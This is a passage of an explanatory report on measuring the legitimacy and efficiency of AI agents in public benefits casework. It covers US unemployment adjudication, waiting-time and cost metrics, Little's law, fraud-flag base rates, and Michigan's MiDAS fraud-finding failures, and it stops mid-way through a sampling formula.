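# Legitimacy and efficiency scorecards for AI agents in public administration

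## Government casework and the AI agents that do it

Government casework means deciding individual cases, such as unemployment benefit claims, tax queries and building permit applications, under public rules. Officials did it on paper for most of the twentieth century, and later with software that applied fixed rules. In the last few years, agencies have started to use AI agents, which are systems that run on a language model and use tools, such as a records search, to carry out several steps of a task with little direction between steps. In casework, an agent might read an applicant's documents, ask for missing ones and draft a decision. In a few places, it may also issue the decision.

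Agencies mostly want agents because they expect to save time and money, which are easy to count. It is harder to count correct decisions, equal treatment, or how many people with a bad decision managed to get it fixed. An agency that counts only the easy things can look successful while it turns away people who have a legal right to help. A scorecard is meant to prevent this. It is a fixed set of measures that an agency reports together, at regular intervals, and uses to decide whether to keep, change or stop a system. The choice of measures depends on what casework involves. Unemployment insurance in the United States is a useful example because researchers have followed it closely and several states already use AI in it.

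### One claim, step by step

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker whose employer permanently cuts their pay from $35 to $25 an hour, blaming the budget. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38, and the worker quits within a week. The question is whether the state should pay unemployment benefit.

The worker first applies to the state agency, explaining how and why the job ended. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, then checks whether the worker earned enough over a set period and whether the job ended through no fault of the worker's own. The employer can dispute the worker's account. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in detail and reports that in 2022 only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied, and most of the others thought they were ineligible. Bad advice can make this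 worse. When Ho and colleagues tested Indiana's chatbot for claimants, it gave personal eligibility advice and got the earnings rule wrong.

The next step is fact-finding. Nobody has yet asked whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, or whether the worker objected before leaving, and both matter under Colorado's rules. The adjudicator sends questions to one or both sides and waits, sometimes for weeks. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues shadowed Colorado adjudicators before running a trial of an AI aid there. Many adjudicators kept private "question banks" in spreadsheets and copied questions from them, editing each to fit the claim. Newer staff struggle to write good questions and may miss the one that matters. The agency then makes a premature decision, made before it knows the facts the law requires.

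The agency decides the case by applying the law to those facts. Two careful officials could disagree about whether a pay cut was "unreasonable". The agency can refuse someone who had a right to the money (a wrongful denial) or pay someone who had none (a wrongful grant). A wrongful grant can hurt the recipient too, when the agency later reclaims the money.

The worker then gets a notice with the outcome and the reasons. If the notice gave only the outcome, the worker would have no way to know if the agency had made a mistake, such as wrongly assuming that the worker had accepted the lower rate. Federal auditors deduct points for poor written reasons as well as for legal errors.

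Finally, either side can appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes over agency decisions. A wrong decision stands if the person affected never appeals, but the main danger at this stage is delay. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a disability appeal to end, and an estimated 7% died waiting.

### Mass adjudication before AI

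If nothing goes wrong, an unemployment claimant receives the first payment two to three weeks after filing. Agencies have to process many such claims at once. Casework that involves thousands or millions of decisions a year is called mass adjudication, and American agencies together decide more cases than all the federal courts. In 2020, roughly one in eight American adults received unemployment benefits, and nearly 40 million people received food aid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP).

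Delay, error and inconsistency were common in this system long before language models. Staffing explains much of the delay. Federal funding for running state unemployment offices depends on the number of claims, which was at a historic low just before the pandemic and then jumped to between eleven and thirty-three times its previous level. Under the federal funding formula, Minnesota needed about 4,000 staff but had 1,500. Hiring was slow to help because official training takes six to eight weeks and experienced staff have to stop their own work to give it. After California hired extra staff, some tasks took two to five times as long. Nationally, the share of first payments made within three weeks fell from about 90% to nearly 50%, and it stayed under 80% until 2023.

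The errors are harder to blame on the pandemic. Federal reviewers judged 34% of SNAP denials improper in 2019 and 45% in 2023, although SNAP applications rose only about 10% during the pandemic. These rates count both wrong outcomes and faulty procedure, so the share of families wrongly denied food aid is probably smaller. Magesh and colleagues call a system "benefits roulette" when the result may depend more on who gets the file than on what is in it. Part of the reason for this inconsistency is that the rules are long and hard to learn. One California adjudicator still called himself "the new guy" after seventeen years, and Colorado's code on labor and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words.

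Caseloads may now rise because applicants have AI too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI tools may have caused a surge in submissions. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload to AI-generated claims. AI does not fit as an explanation for every surge, since only some began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan see the highest near-term risk in services that are complex and worth money to the applicant, which fairly describes most benefits.

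### Rules, risk scores and agents

"Automation" covers systems that behave very differently. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes, but three groups are enough for casework.

In fixed-rule systems, programmers write the law as code, such as an instruction to refuse a claim if earnings fall below a threshold. Florida and Texas run benefits platforms of this kind. The same facts always give the same answer, and an expert can read the rule. Problems arise when programmers get the law wrong, or when a rule that looks neutral treats some groups unfairly. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses anyone out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave. A fixed rule can check whether the worker with the pay cut earned enough, but not whether the cut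 was unreasonable.

A risk score is a number that a statistical model trained on past cases assigns to a new case. Agencies typically use risk scores to select people for checks, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does with unusual tax returns. Wisconsin used them during the pandemic to pay people faster. Its model scored claims that were on hold, released those that looked sound and left the rest to staff. State officials credited it with clearing a large backlog in a month. But the state agency had checked the model's accuracy only before launch, and projected weekly error rates over its six months of use ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%.

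An agent goes further because it can do the fact-finding. It reads free text, chooses what to ask and whom, and writes up the answers. In the pay cut example, an agent might ask the employer for the letter announcing the cut and the worker for a payslip, but never ask whether colleagues took the same cut. The official would then receive a neat summary with a gap that is very hard to see from the summary alone. A check on the final decision would probably miss it too, which is why Rystrøm and colleagues want agencies to monitor an agent's whole course of action while it runs.

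Afane and colleagues gave four leading AI platforms Colorado's statutes and official guidance, along with claims that lacked a necessary fact. The platforms should have asked for more information, but they tended to answer yes or no, and on average they got 15% of these claims right. Firmer instructions to hold back made the models hold back on clear claims as well. Accuracy over all claims reached 89% when the system had to list every legal requirement first, check the facts against each, and decide only when nothing was missing. The weakness therefore looks fixable for an agency that knows to test for it, though the study tested only whether a system notices a missing fact, not how well it obtains one.

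### How much the agency hands over

Agencies also differ in how much of a decision they hand to an agent. At the lowest level, the agent gathers and organises material and an official decides. Riverside County, California, is developing an agent to help caseworkers enrol residents in benefit programmes (Route Fifty, *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship'*, 2025). The IRS is piloting an agent that will build a fraud case and hand it to an employee to decide (Bracken, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, 2026). New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim (Axios, *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Worcestershire, an English county, has AI support for bus pass applications (Lepone, *AI helps Worcestershire CC process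 2,500 bus pass applications*, 2026).

One level up, the agent recommends an outcome and an official accepts or rejects it, as at Nevada's unemployment agency. Above that, the agent decides and an official reviews some or all of its decisions. The vendor Promise describes a benefits agent that decides cases itself but sends complex and borderline ones to full human review. At the top level, the system decides alone. Kansas now leaves some unemployment claims to "auto-adjudication", according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), though fixed rules rather than an agent may make those decisions. Automated decisions based on fixed rules are not new. By May 2024, 28 states were making mostly automated, on-the-spot decisions on applications to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

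In practice the levels overlap. An official with a long queue may approve an agent's recommendations without checking them, so that an agent only meant to recommend in effect decides alone. Under US Department of Labor rules, only merit staff (civil servants hired on merit) may determine eligibility. The boundary is blurry, but Ho and colleagues think many state tools already do work reserved for these staff. Wisconsin responded by letting its model grant benefits but never refuse them.

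Budget pressure, however, works against human oversight. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. Rojas was speaking about AI work in general, not casework, and wanted tight limits on what agents can access. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) insist that people will go on processing benefits claims, as Robles (2026) reported in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*.

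### Legitimacy, and two views of speed

A decision has legitimacy when it is lawful and fairly made, the person affected can challenge it, and someone answers for it. A decision is fairly made, or procedurally fair, when that person gets notice, a chance to be heard, reasons, and an unbiased decision-maker. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it put right. A right of appeal does little for a worker whose letter contains no reasons. Accountability means that an identifiable office must explain the decision, take questions on it and bear the consequences. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between officials and machines. It attributes them to choices about how to design the system and the office around it, so an agency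 can avoid them by keeping a clear human chain of responsibility.

Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which the people affected by a decision accept it as rightful, and researchers measure it with surveys. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls this public recognition simply "legitimacy" and argues that good performance does not guarantee it. Acceptance does not guarantee good performance either, since a courteous, well-written letter might lead people to accept an unlawful refusal.

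One view is that faster casework is more legitimate because delay is itself unfair. Federal law requires states to pay unemployment benefits in full "when due", but early in the pandemic around 250,000 applicants waited more than seventy days. Even a correct decision after that long comes too late for rent already due. On this view, arbitrary variation is also unfair, so a system that decides similar claims quickly and consistently makes casework more legitimate. Ho and colleagues lean towards this view. They expect well-implemented AI to cut waits from months to days, but they also argue that an agency that adopts it without evaluation probably violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

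The opposing view is that agencies tend to gain speed by weakening safeguards. Abiri, drawing on the legal scholars Calo and Citron, lists what can be lost: a fair process before a sanction, reasons people can follow, a public say in the rules, and records good enough for a court to review. Accuracy alone does not make up for these losses. Arkansas, for example, cut home-care hours with an algorithm that nobody on its staff could at first explain.

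Part of this dispute is about whether speed reduces quality, a factual question on which the evidence is mixed. During the pandemic, unemployment payments slowed while the share of decisions that passed federal quality audits fell from over 80% to below 60%. More capacity, human or machine, might have improved both speed and quality. On the IRS telephone help line, by contrast, quality rose as service slowed. Wrong or incomplete answers fell from 38% in 1987 to 9% by 2008, but over those years callers waited longer and fewer of them got through. It seems likely that an overwhelmed office can improve both speed and quality, while a reasonably run one has to choose between them. Nobody can tell from an agency's speed figures alone which situation it is in.

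### Who publishes a joint scorecard?

The US Department of Labor publishes something close to a legitimacy and efficiency scorecard for each state's unemployment insurance programme. It reports the share of first payments that arrive within two or three weeks, depending on the state, and treats 87% as acceptable. It also reports an audit of 60 to 100 decisions a quarter. Auditors score each decision out of 100 on fact-collection, use of the law and written reasons. A score of 95 passes, and 75% of a state's decisions should pass. From 2010 to 2019 states met that standard 52% of the time. A state that fails writes a corrective action plan (states filed 874 in 2022). The department appears never to have used its one heavier sanction, the withdrawal of all administrative funding. Because the figures cover whole programmes, they would not show an AI agent's mistakes separately from everyone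 else's.

There is less evidence on individual agents. Rystrøm and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no evaluation accurately captures what agents can do in administrative work. Agencies and vendors tend to announce isolated results. Virginia cut permit processing times by nearly 80% with agentic AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). Promise ran its agent on old cases and found it more accurate than the original human review in "a number of" them. Neither result covers speed, correctness and appeals together. More than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots of AI agents, PYMNTS reports, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework or a documented procedure for switching an agent off.

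## Measuring speed, cost and backlog

Agencies use "speed" to mean both the hours an official spends on a file and the weeks an applicant waits for an answer. A benefit claim that takes two hours of work can sit in a queue for six weeks. If an AI agent halves the work, the answer arrives only one hour sooner, unless the office uses the spare time to reach waiting files earlier. A scorecard therefore has to record working time and waiting time separately.

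### The applicant's wait

Time to first decision runs from the day a person applies to the day the agency issues its first decision. An agency could make this time look shorter by counting only from the day it considers the file complete, and an AI agent that asks for missing documents would give the agency many chances to do so.

Time to final settlement runs on until the case closes for good, after any reopening or appeal. Leaving reopened cases aside, the average is:

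average time to final settlement = average time to first decision + (share of cases appealed × average length of an appeal)

The part in brackets can be large. British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in spring 2025, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Suppose an office takes ten weeks to make a first decision, 12% of applicants appeal, and appeals take 50 weeks. The average case then takes 10 + (0.12 × 50) = 16 weeks. Now suppose an agent cuts the first decision to six weeks, but the decisions are worse and 24% of applicants appeal. The average becomes 6 + (0.24 × 50) = 18 weeks. The office could report a 40% cut in first-decision times even though its applicants wait two weeks longer on average.

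Averages of any kind also hide individual waits. Agencies often report the median, the wait of the person in the middle of the list. Take ten applicants who wait 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 150 and 200 days. The median is 9.5 days and the mean is about 42. If an agent halves the eight short waits and leaves the two long ones unchanged, the median halves. It would still halve if the two long waits doubled. Agents may well produce this pattern, since routine files are the easiest to hand over and a file with a disputed fact still needs a person. An agency can expose the problem by also reporting the 90th percentile, the wait that nine in ten people do not exceed. In the example, it is 150 days both before and after the agent is introduced.

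The figures look even better if the agency counts only closed cases. The two slow files do not appear while they remain open, so the longest recorded wait is 12 days. The scorecard therefore also needs to include the number and age of open cases.

### Little's law

The number of open cases also provides a check on the waits that an agency reports. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, is:

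open cases = arrivals per week × average wait in weeks

If 1,000 claims arrive each week and the average wait is six weeks, an average of 6,000 claims are open at any time. In an office that handles claims in order, 6,000 new claims join the queue behind each claim during its six-week wait. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for averages whatever order the office works in, provided that it settles about as many claims as it receives over the period. Outsiders can use it to check the figures in a press release. If an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and has 6,000 open files but reports an average wait of three weeks, it has left something out, very possibly its oldest files.

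The same arithmetic shows who benefits when an agent saves staff time. Suppose each claim takes two hours and the office has 2,000 staff hours a week, just enough for the 1,000 new claims it receives. An agent then cuts the work to one hour, so the office can truthfully report that it has halved the staff time per claim, whatever it does with the hours saved. If it keeps all its staff, it can settle 2,000 claims a week and clear its backlog of 6,000 in about six weeks. If it cuts half its staff, it still settles 1,000 a week, and the backlog and the six-week wait remain.

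### Cost per case, with appeals

Throughput is the number of cases an agency finally settles per unit of time, and cases per staff hour relates that number to effort:

cases per staff hour = cases finally settled ÷ all staff hours spent on them

The calculation of cases handled per hour includes all the time spent checking the agent's drafts, reopening files and hearing appeals. An office that makes 1,000 first decisions in 500 hours seems to handle two cases an hour. If 120 people appeal and each appeal takes five hours, the office needs another 600 hours and actually handles about 0.9 cases an hour.

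Cost per case works in the same way:

cost per case = cost of a first decision + (share of cases appealed × cost of an appeal)

| | Cheap first decision | Careful first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of first decision | €8 | €40 |
| Share appealed | 12% | 3% |
| Cost of an appeal | €400 | €400 |
| Appeal cost spread over all cases | €48 | €12 |
| Cost per case | €56 | €52 |

The careful decision costs five times as much to make, €40 rather than €8, but is cheaper once appeals are included. Each appeal costs €400, so the extra €32 is recovered if the careful process prevents eight appeals in every hundred cases. With 3% of careful decisions appealed, the cheap process costs less overall only if fewer than 11% of its decisions are appealed. An agency may never notice that its appeal rate has passed 11%, because the appeals come months later and are often paid for from a tribunal's budget.

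The formula rewards an agency when people give up, which is a serious weakness. If applicants stop appealing because they cannot understand the refusal letter, cost per case falls. Only a count of the wrong decisions the agency corrects can distinguish that from a real improvement. The formula also leaves out what a wrong decision costs the applicant, such as rent arrears or a loan taken out to cover the gap.

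### What three agencies have published

Worcestershire County Council publishes a count of work done, which is the simplest kind of figure. Its bus pass agent checks the documents that people upload and flags wrong photographs, dates of birth and proofs of address. Lepone reported that in the agent's first eight months the council used it to process almost 2,500 applications and check nearly 7,500 documents, or roughly 70 applications a week with three documents each. The agent also caught hundreds of problems early, which spared some residents a second round of contact with the council. This is a sensible use of an agent, and a wrong flag on a photograph is fairly easy to fix. But Lepone gives no number of rejections, false flags or appeals, and no waiting times from before or after the launch, so readers can't tell whether residents now get a bus pass sooner.

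The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools built on language models. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searches official information about applicants' home countries. Between May and December 2024 the department gave each tool to a test group of caseworkers and compared them with colleagues who worked without it. Caseworkers logged their own times. Those with the summaries spent 23 fewer minutes (32%) reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review normally takes a little over 70 minutes. The search tool cut 37 minutes from each case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Reviewers who sampled the finished decisions found similar quality with and without the tools.

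The 23-minute saving applies to summaries that technical specialists had already checked, and it leaves out the specialists' own time. They read every summary before the pilot's caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. If a check takes a specialist more than 23 minutes, there is no saving. If the department drops the check, about one in eleven summaries will reach a caseworker with errors or omissions. Some caseworkers said they saved very little time even with the checked summaries, because these did not show where in the transcript each fact came from.

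The pilot was also small. It compared 334 cases with summaries against 95 without, in two units that took part because they were available, and the Home Office said it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. When a member of Parliament asked about error rates a year later, in April 2026, the Home Office minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, still gave the pilot's figure of 9%. A week later Norris told Parliament that the summarising tool had gone live and that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in use. Norris added that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. If they do, the tool can save time only by helping them find their way around a case, which is how several of them described it in the pilot.

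Nevada's figures are the most dramatic and the hardest to verify. In 2024 the state's unemployment agency contracted with Google for a tool that drafts rulings from the transcripts and documents of appeal hearings. The referee who heard the appeal must approve each ruling. At the time, The Nevada Independent reported, referees took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, and officials expected the AI to take five minutes.

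The plan was partly a response to a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals left over from the pandemic. But Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said in 2024 that staff had already cut the backlog to fewer than 5,000. The tool had not launched by then, so it cannot have cleared most of the backlog. Yet in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, presented the backlog being "pretty much caught up" as a result of the project.

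The agency then entered the project for an award. In its submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), it claimed to have cut "decision turnaround time" by up to 75%. Elsewhere it describes the main achievement as a reduction in "case preparation time", which is a different measure. A claimant who waits weeks for a hearing gains little if the referee writes the ruling faster afterwards. The agency also claimed a significant improvement in consistency but gave no figure.

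In March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that poor accuracy had delayed the launch. The tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. Sewell said the agency had fixed both faults. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 conflict, most likely because officials in 2025 were describing trials as if they were normal service. A later opinion piece, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, treats the tool as in use. All of the agency's figures for time saved predate that piece.

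Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool would save time only if referees reviewed the drafts in a cursory way. Stanfield answered that three to five minutes of checking is enough because the referee sat through the hearing and knows what to look for. By 2026 the agency had raised its estimate to between 10 and 30 minutes, which still leaves a large saving on a ruling that takes three hours to write. The contract requires the draft to be correct nine times out of ten. If a referee spends 20 minutes on each review and rewrites every tenth ruling from scratch, the average is 20 + 18 = 38 minutes, against 180 without the tool. But a referee can write some rulings on simple appeals in 10 or 15 minutes, and reviewing a draft of those could take longer than writing them.

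The saving also has to cover the tool's price, which had reached $2.6 million. If a referee's time costs the state $60 an hour (an assumed figure), saving 142 minutes is worth $142 per appeal, and Nevada would have to use the tool on around 18,000 appeals to recover the money. That is more than three times the backlog that remained in 2024. New appeals could make up the difference over some years, but the case for buying the tool was much stronger when 40,000 people were waiting.

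### When applicants have agents too

These calculations assume a constant number of applications, but that number may change. People now use AI to write to the government, and Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini involve dealing with government. They use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and puts a service under substantial strain. They argue that applying has always taken effort, because people have to find out what they are entitled to, fill in forms, collect documents and put up with being passed from office to office. When an agent takes over some of this work, more people find it worthwhile to apply. Easier access has had this effect before. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems to the city, reports rose by 33%.

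Schmitz and colleagues scanned 2,288 services in twelve countries and found 84 possible cases where an official or another reputable source had attributed a change in demand to AI. Government officials were the source in 58 of them. Half of the 84 cases involved both more requests and longer or more complicated ones. Longer requests were more common, appearing in 90% of cases, and some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In almost every case, people used AI to write the text and then submitted it themselves. The study found no agents yet that work through a government website on their own.

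This is decent evidence that flooding happens but poor evidence of its scale. Officials and journalists can overstate it by wrongly attributing a rise in demand to AI. Officials could also easily miss a surge in benefit claims made on forms with short boxes, because they can recognise AI's style in a long letter but not in such short answers.

A surge in claims can cancel out a speed gain. Suppose the office in the earlier example, with 2,000 staff hours and 1,000 claims a week, uses an agent that cuts the work per claim from 2 hours to 1.5. It can now settle 1,333 claims a week. If arrivals grow by 55%, as the caseload of some German social courts did in 2025, the office receives 1,550 claims a week and its backlog grows by 217 a week, or more than 11,000 in a year, even though cases per staff hour have improved by a third. Longer files can have a similar effect. If arrivals rise by only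 20%, but the extra pages raise the work per claim to 1.8 hours, the office needs 2,160 staff hours a week and has 2,000.

Faster service may itself attract claims, since long waits are among the things that deter people. Some of the unemployed Americans who never apply would qualify, so a rise in claims may partly come from people who were already entitled to benefits. It can also mean wasted effort on both sides. Schmitz and colleagues note that claimants in the German courts now challenge costly refusals more often, with no evidence that they win more often.

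So far the strain has been moderate, and governments have responded in over half of the cases, mostly with small measures. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases and made it harder to submit in 14. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Such barriers work quickly, but they hit poorer people and those less comfortable with computers hardest. They also improve the figures for speed and backlog. By Little's law, fewer applications mean fewer open cases even if the wait stays the same, and an office with fewer claims can also shorten the wait. An agency could therefore meet every speed target by discouraging applications, so the scorecard should show the number of applicants alongside the waiting time.

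## Measuring wrong decisions

A quick answer is little use if it is wrong. An agency can get a case wrong through a wrongful denial, a wrongful grant, a premature decision or a false accusation of fraud. For example, an agency might pay the worker who quit after a pay cut, later notice that this was an overpayment, and conclude that the worker lied when the worker had misread a form. The accusation can bring a penalty several times larger than the overpayment. To catch premature decisions, a reviewer has to look at what the file contained on the day the agency decided, because the outcome of a premature decision may happen to be right.

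A single error rate combines these mistakes. Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims, 800 from people entitled to the benefit and 200 from people who are not.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people refused | 40 | 60 |
| People paid without entitlement | 30 | 10 |
| All wrong decisions | 70 (7%) | 70 (7%) |
| Entitled people refused, as a share of all entitled people | 5% | 7.5% |
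| Wrong refusals, as a share of all refusals | 19% | 24% |

Both offices have a 7% error rate, but Office B turns away 50% more entitled people. The last two rows also show why a scorecard has to fix the denominator for each rate, since Office A could truthfully put its wrongful denials at 5% or at 19%. Federal reviewers judged 45% of food aid denials improper in 2023, but this does not mean that the programme turned away nearly half of the families who qualified. Any of these rates can also be higher for some groups of claimants than for others, which an average hides.

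### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

Fraud is usually much rarer than honest claiming, and that makes false accusations hard to avoid. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of the honest claims. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims. But 5% of the 99,000 honest claims is 4,950, so the share of flags that are right is:

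900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) = about 15%

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are fraudulent. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 9,000 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so two flags in three would be right. In a test file where half the claims are fraudulent, about 95% of its flags would be right. A vendor could honestly report the 95% figure, and the agency that bought the software would still find that most of its flags pointed at honest people.

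Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The software in the example sorts 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or about 95%, but software that never flagged anyone would score 99%. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the agency would have to cut false flags from 4,950 to 100.

Even when an official checks each flag, many honest people can still be accused. Suppose the official confirms all 900 true cases and clears four in five of the people wrongly flagged. That still leaves 990 honest people accused, more than the 900 who committed fraud. A scorecard therefore needs to report both the share of fraud that the system catches and the share of final fraud findings that a fresh investigation confirms.

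### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS applied fixed rules and had no language model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described its workings in detail in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five former claimants. One of the state's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

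Under Michigan law, fraud requires that the claimant caused an overpayment by intentionally misstating or hiding something important. MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers for a weekly breakdown, and when it got none, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally over thirteen weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 in every week, including nine weeks on benefits. The agency told one of the plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, that she had earned $733.45 in each of thirteen consecutive weeks. It demanded that she repay $4,706 and pay a penalty of $18,824.

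When MiDAS flagged a claimant, it sent them a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a choice of eight answers. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even if they had just denied giving false information. So did anyone who answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them. Claimants had ten days to reply online or fourteen by post, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as proof of intentional fraud. When the US Department of Labor inspected a set of fraud findings in 2015, most rested on an unreturned questionnaire.

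The agency contacted people in ways that made them unlikely to respond. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so many of the people it flagged had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. People who had chosen paperless contact got an email that told them to look at their account but didn't mention fraud. Others got a letter at their last known address. When the post office returned a letter, nobody updated the system, and MiDAS kept sending letters to the same address.

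After the fraud finding, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number, often under different case numbers. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The other stated that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency but gave no reason. In a separate list, the agency demanded repayment, a penalty of two or four times the sum, and interest of 1% a month. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and then from wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Not every claimant was uninformed, however. Someone opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails.

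Claimants who did everything right could also lose money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, whom the agency told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the matter was still open. That September it reviewed the information he had sent, accepted that he had been entitled to every payment, and returned the money. Afane and colleagues report that at least one person took her own life after the agency imposed $50,000 in penalties.

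### What Michigan's review found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later re-examined its old findings. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
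| Flagged by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals, and the agency owed $20.8 million in refunds. The count excludes 4,955 cases, only about 7% of the total, that claimants had already settled through appeals.

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an early stage of the review, when the state had looked at 22,427 of about 53,600 computer-decided cases (Associated Press, 2017). Ho and colleagues apply it to nearly 40,000 people, but the rate for all computer-decided cases was 85%. The federal court wrote of 67,740 individuals, but that is almost exactly the number of cases (62,784 reviewed plus 4,955 appealed). The agency put the number of people at 49,910, since some had more than one case.

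The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. If so, MiDAS mostly mislabelled wrongful grants as fraud. But the agency had an interest in this reading, and its own figures give some reason to doubt it. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had played some part. In 72% of them, the finding had relied on wages averaged over the quarter. Employers often would not supply the weekly figures, so in many of these cases nobody could tell whether there had been an overpayment.

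Staff involvement did not prevent error, as the 44% reversal rate shows, and it was often slight. Staff could type in a claimant's answers or click to record that none had arrived, and when they made the fraud decision themselves, they used the same rules as the software. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered old questionnaire answers and opened the file, and about four hours later MiDAS closed it with a fraud finding. Another employee testified that she saw no sign of automatic decision-making in the case. Such slight involvement probably explains why the agency could estimate that only 14.8% of its findings came from "auto-adjudication", while its own review classed 40,195 cases, well over half, as decided by computer.

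### The lawsuits

The federal case that forced the review, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and settled in February 2017. The agency agreed to re-examine its findings, and its examiners overturned every finding based on a claimant's failure to respond.

Cahoo and four other plaintiffs wanted damages for everyone affected. The district judge found "strong evidence" that MiDAS failed basic requirements of due process, but refused to let them sue on behalf of the whole group because the faults had affected people differently. Some never got the notices, while others could not understand them. In 2023 the federal appeals court ruled, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, that the two agency supervisors still in the case were immune. The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped drawing benefits when the agency accused them, and they lost money only months or years after notices that offered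 an appeal. The court did not decide whether the notices were lawful, but held that no earlier case had clearly settled the question.

Bauserman's lawsuit in the state courts did win compensation. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 the court held that they could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), about 3,200 people had joined the case, so the average share is around $6,250 before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. The refunds and the settlement total almost $41 million, compared with $52 million for MiDAS itself.

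### Auditing a random sample

Michigan found its errors by reviewing more than 60,000 old cases, which took until 2017. A random sample would have revealed the problem in the first few weeks. If 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, properly investigating fifty chosen at random would have shown an error rate between about 75% and 95%.

Smaller error rates take larger samples. Finding out whether a decision was right takes at least as much work as making it, so an agency wants to check no more cases than it needs. The usual formula is:

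cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

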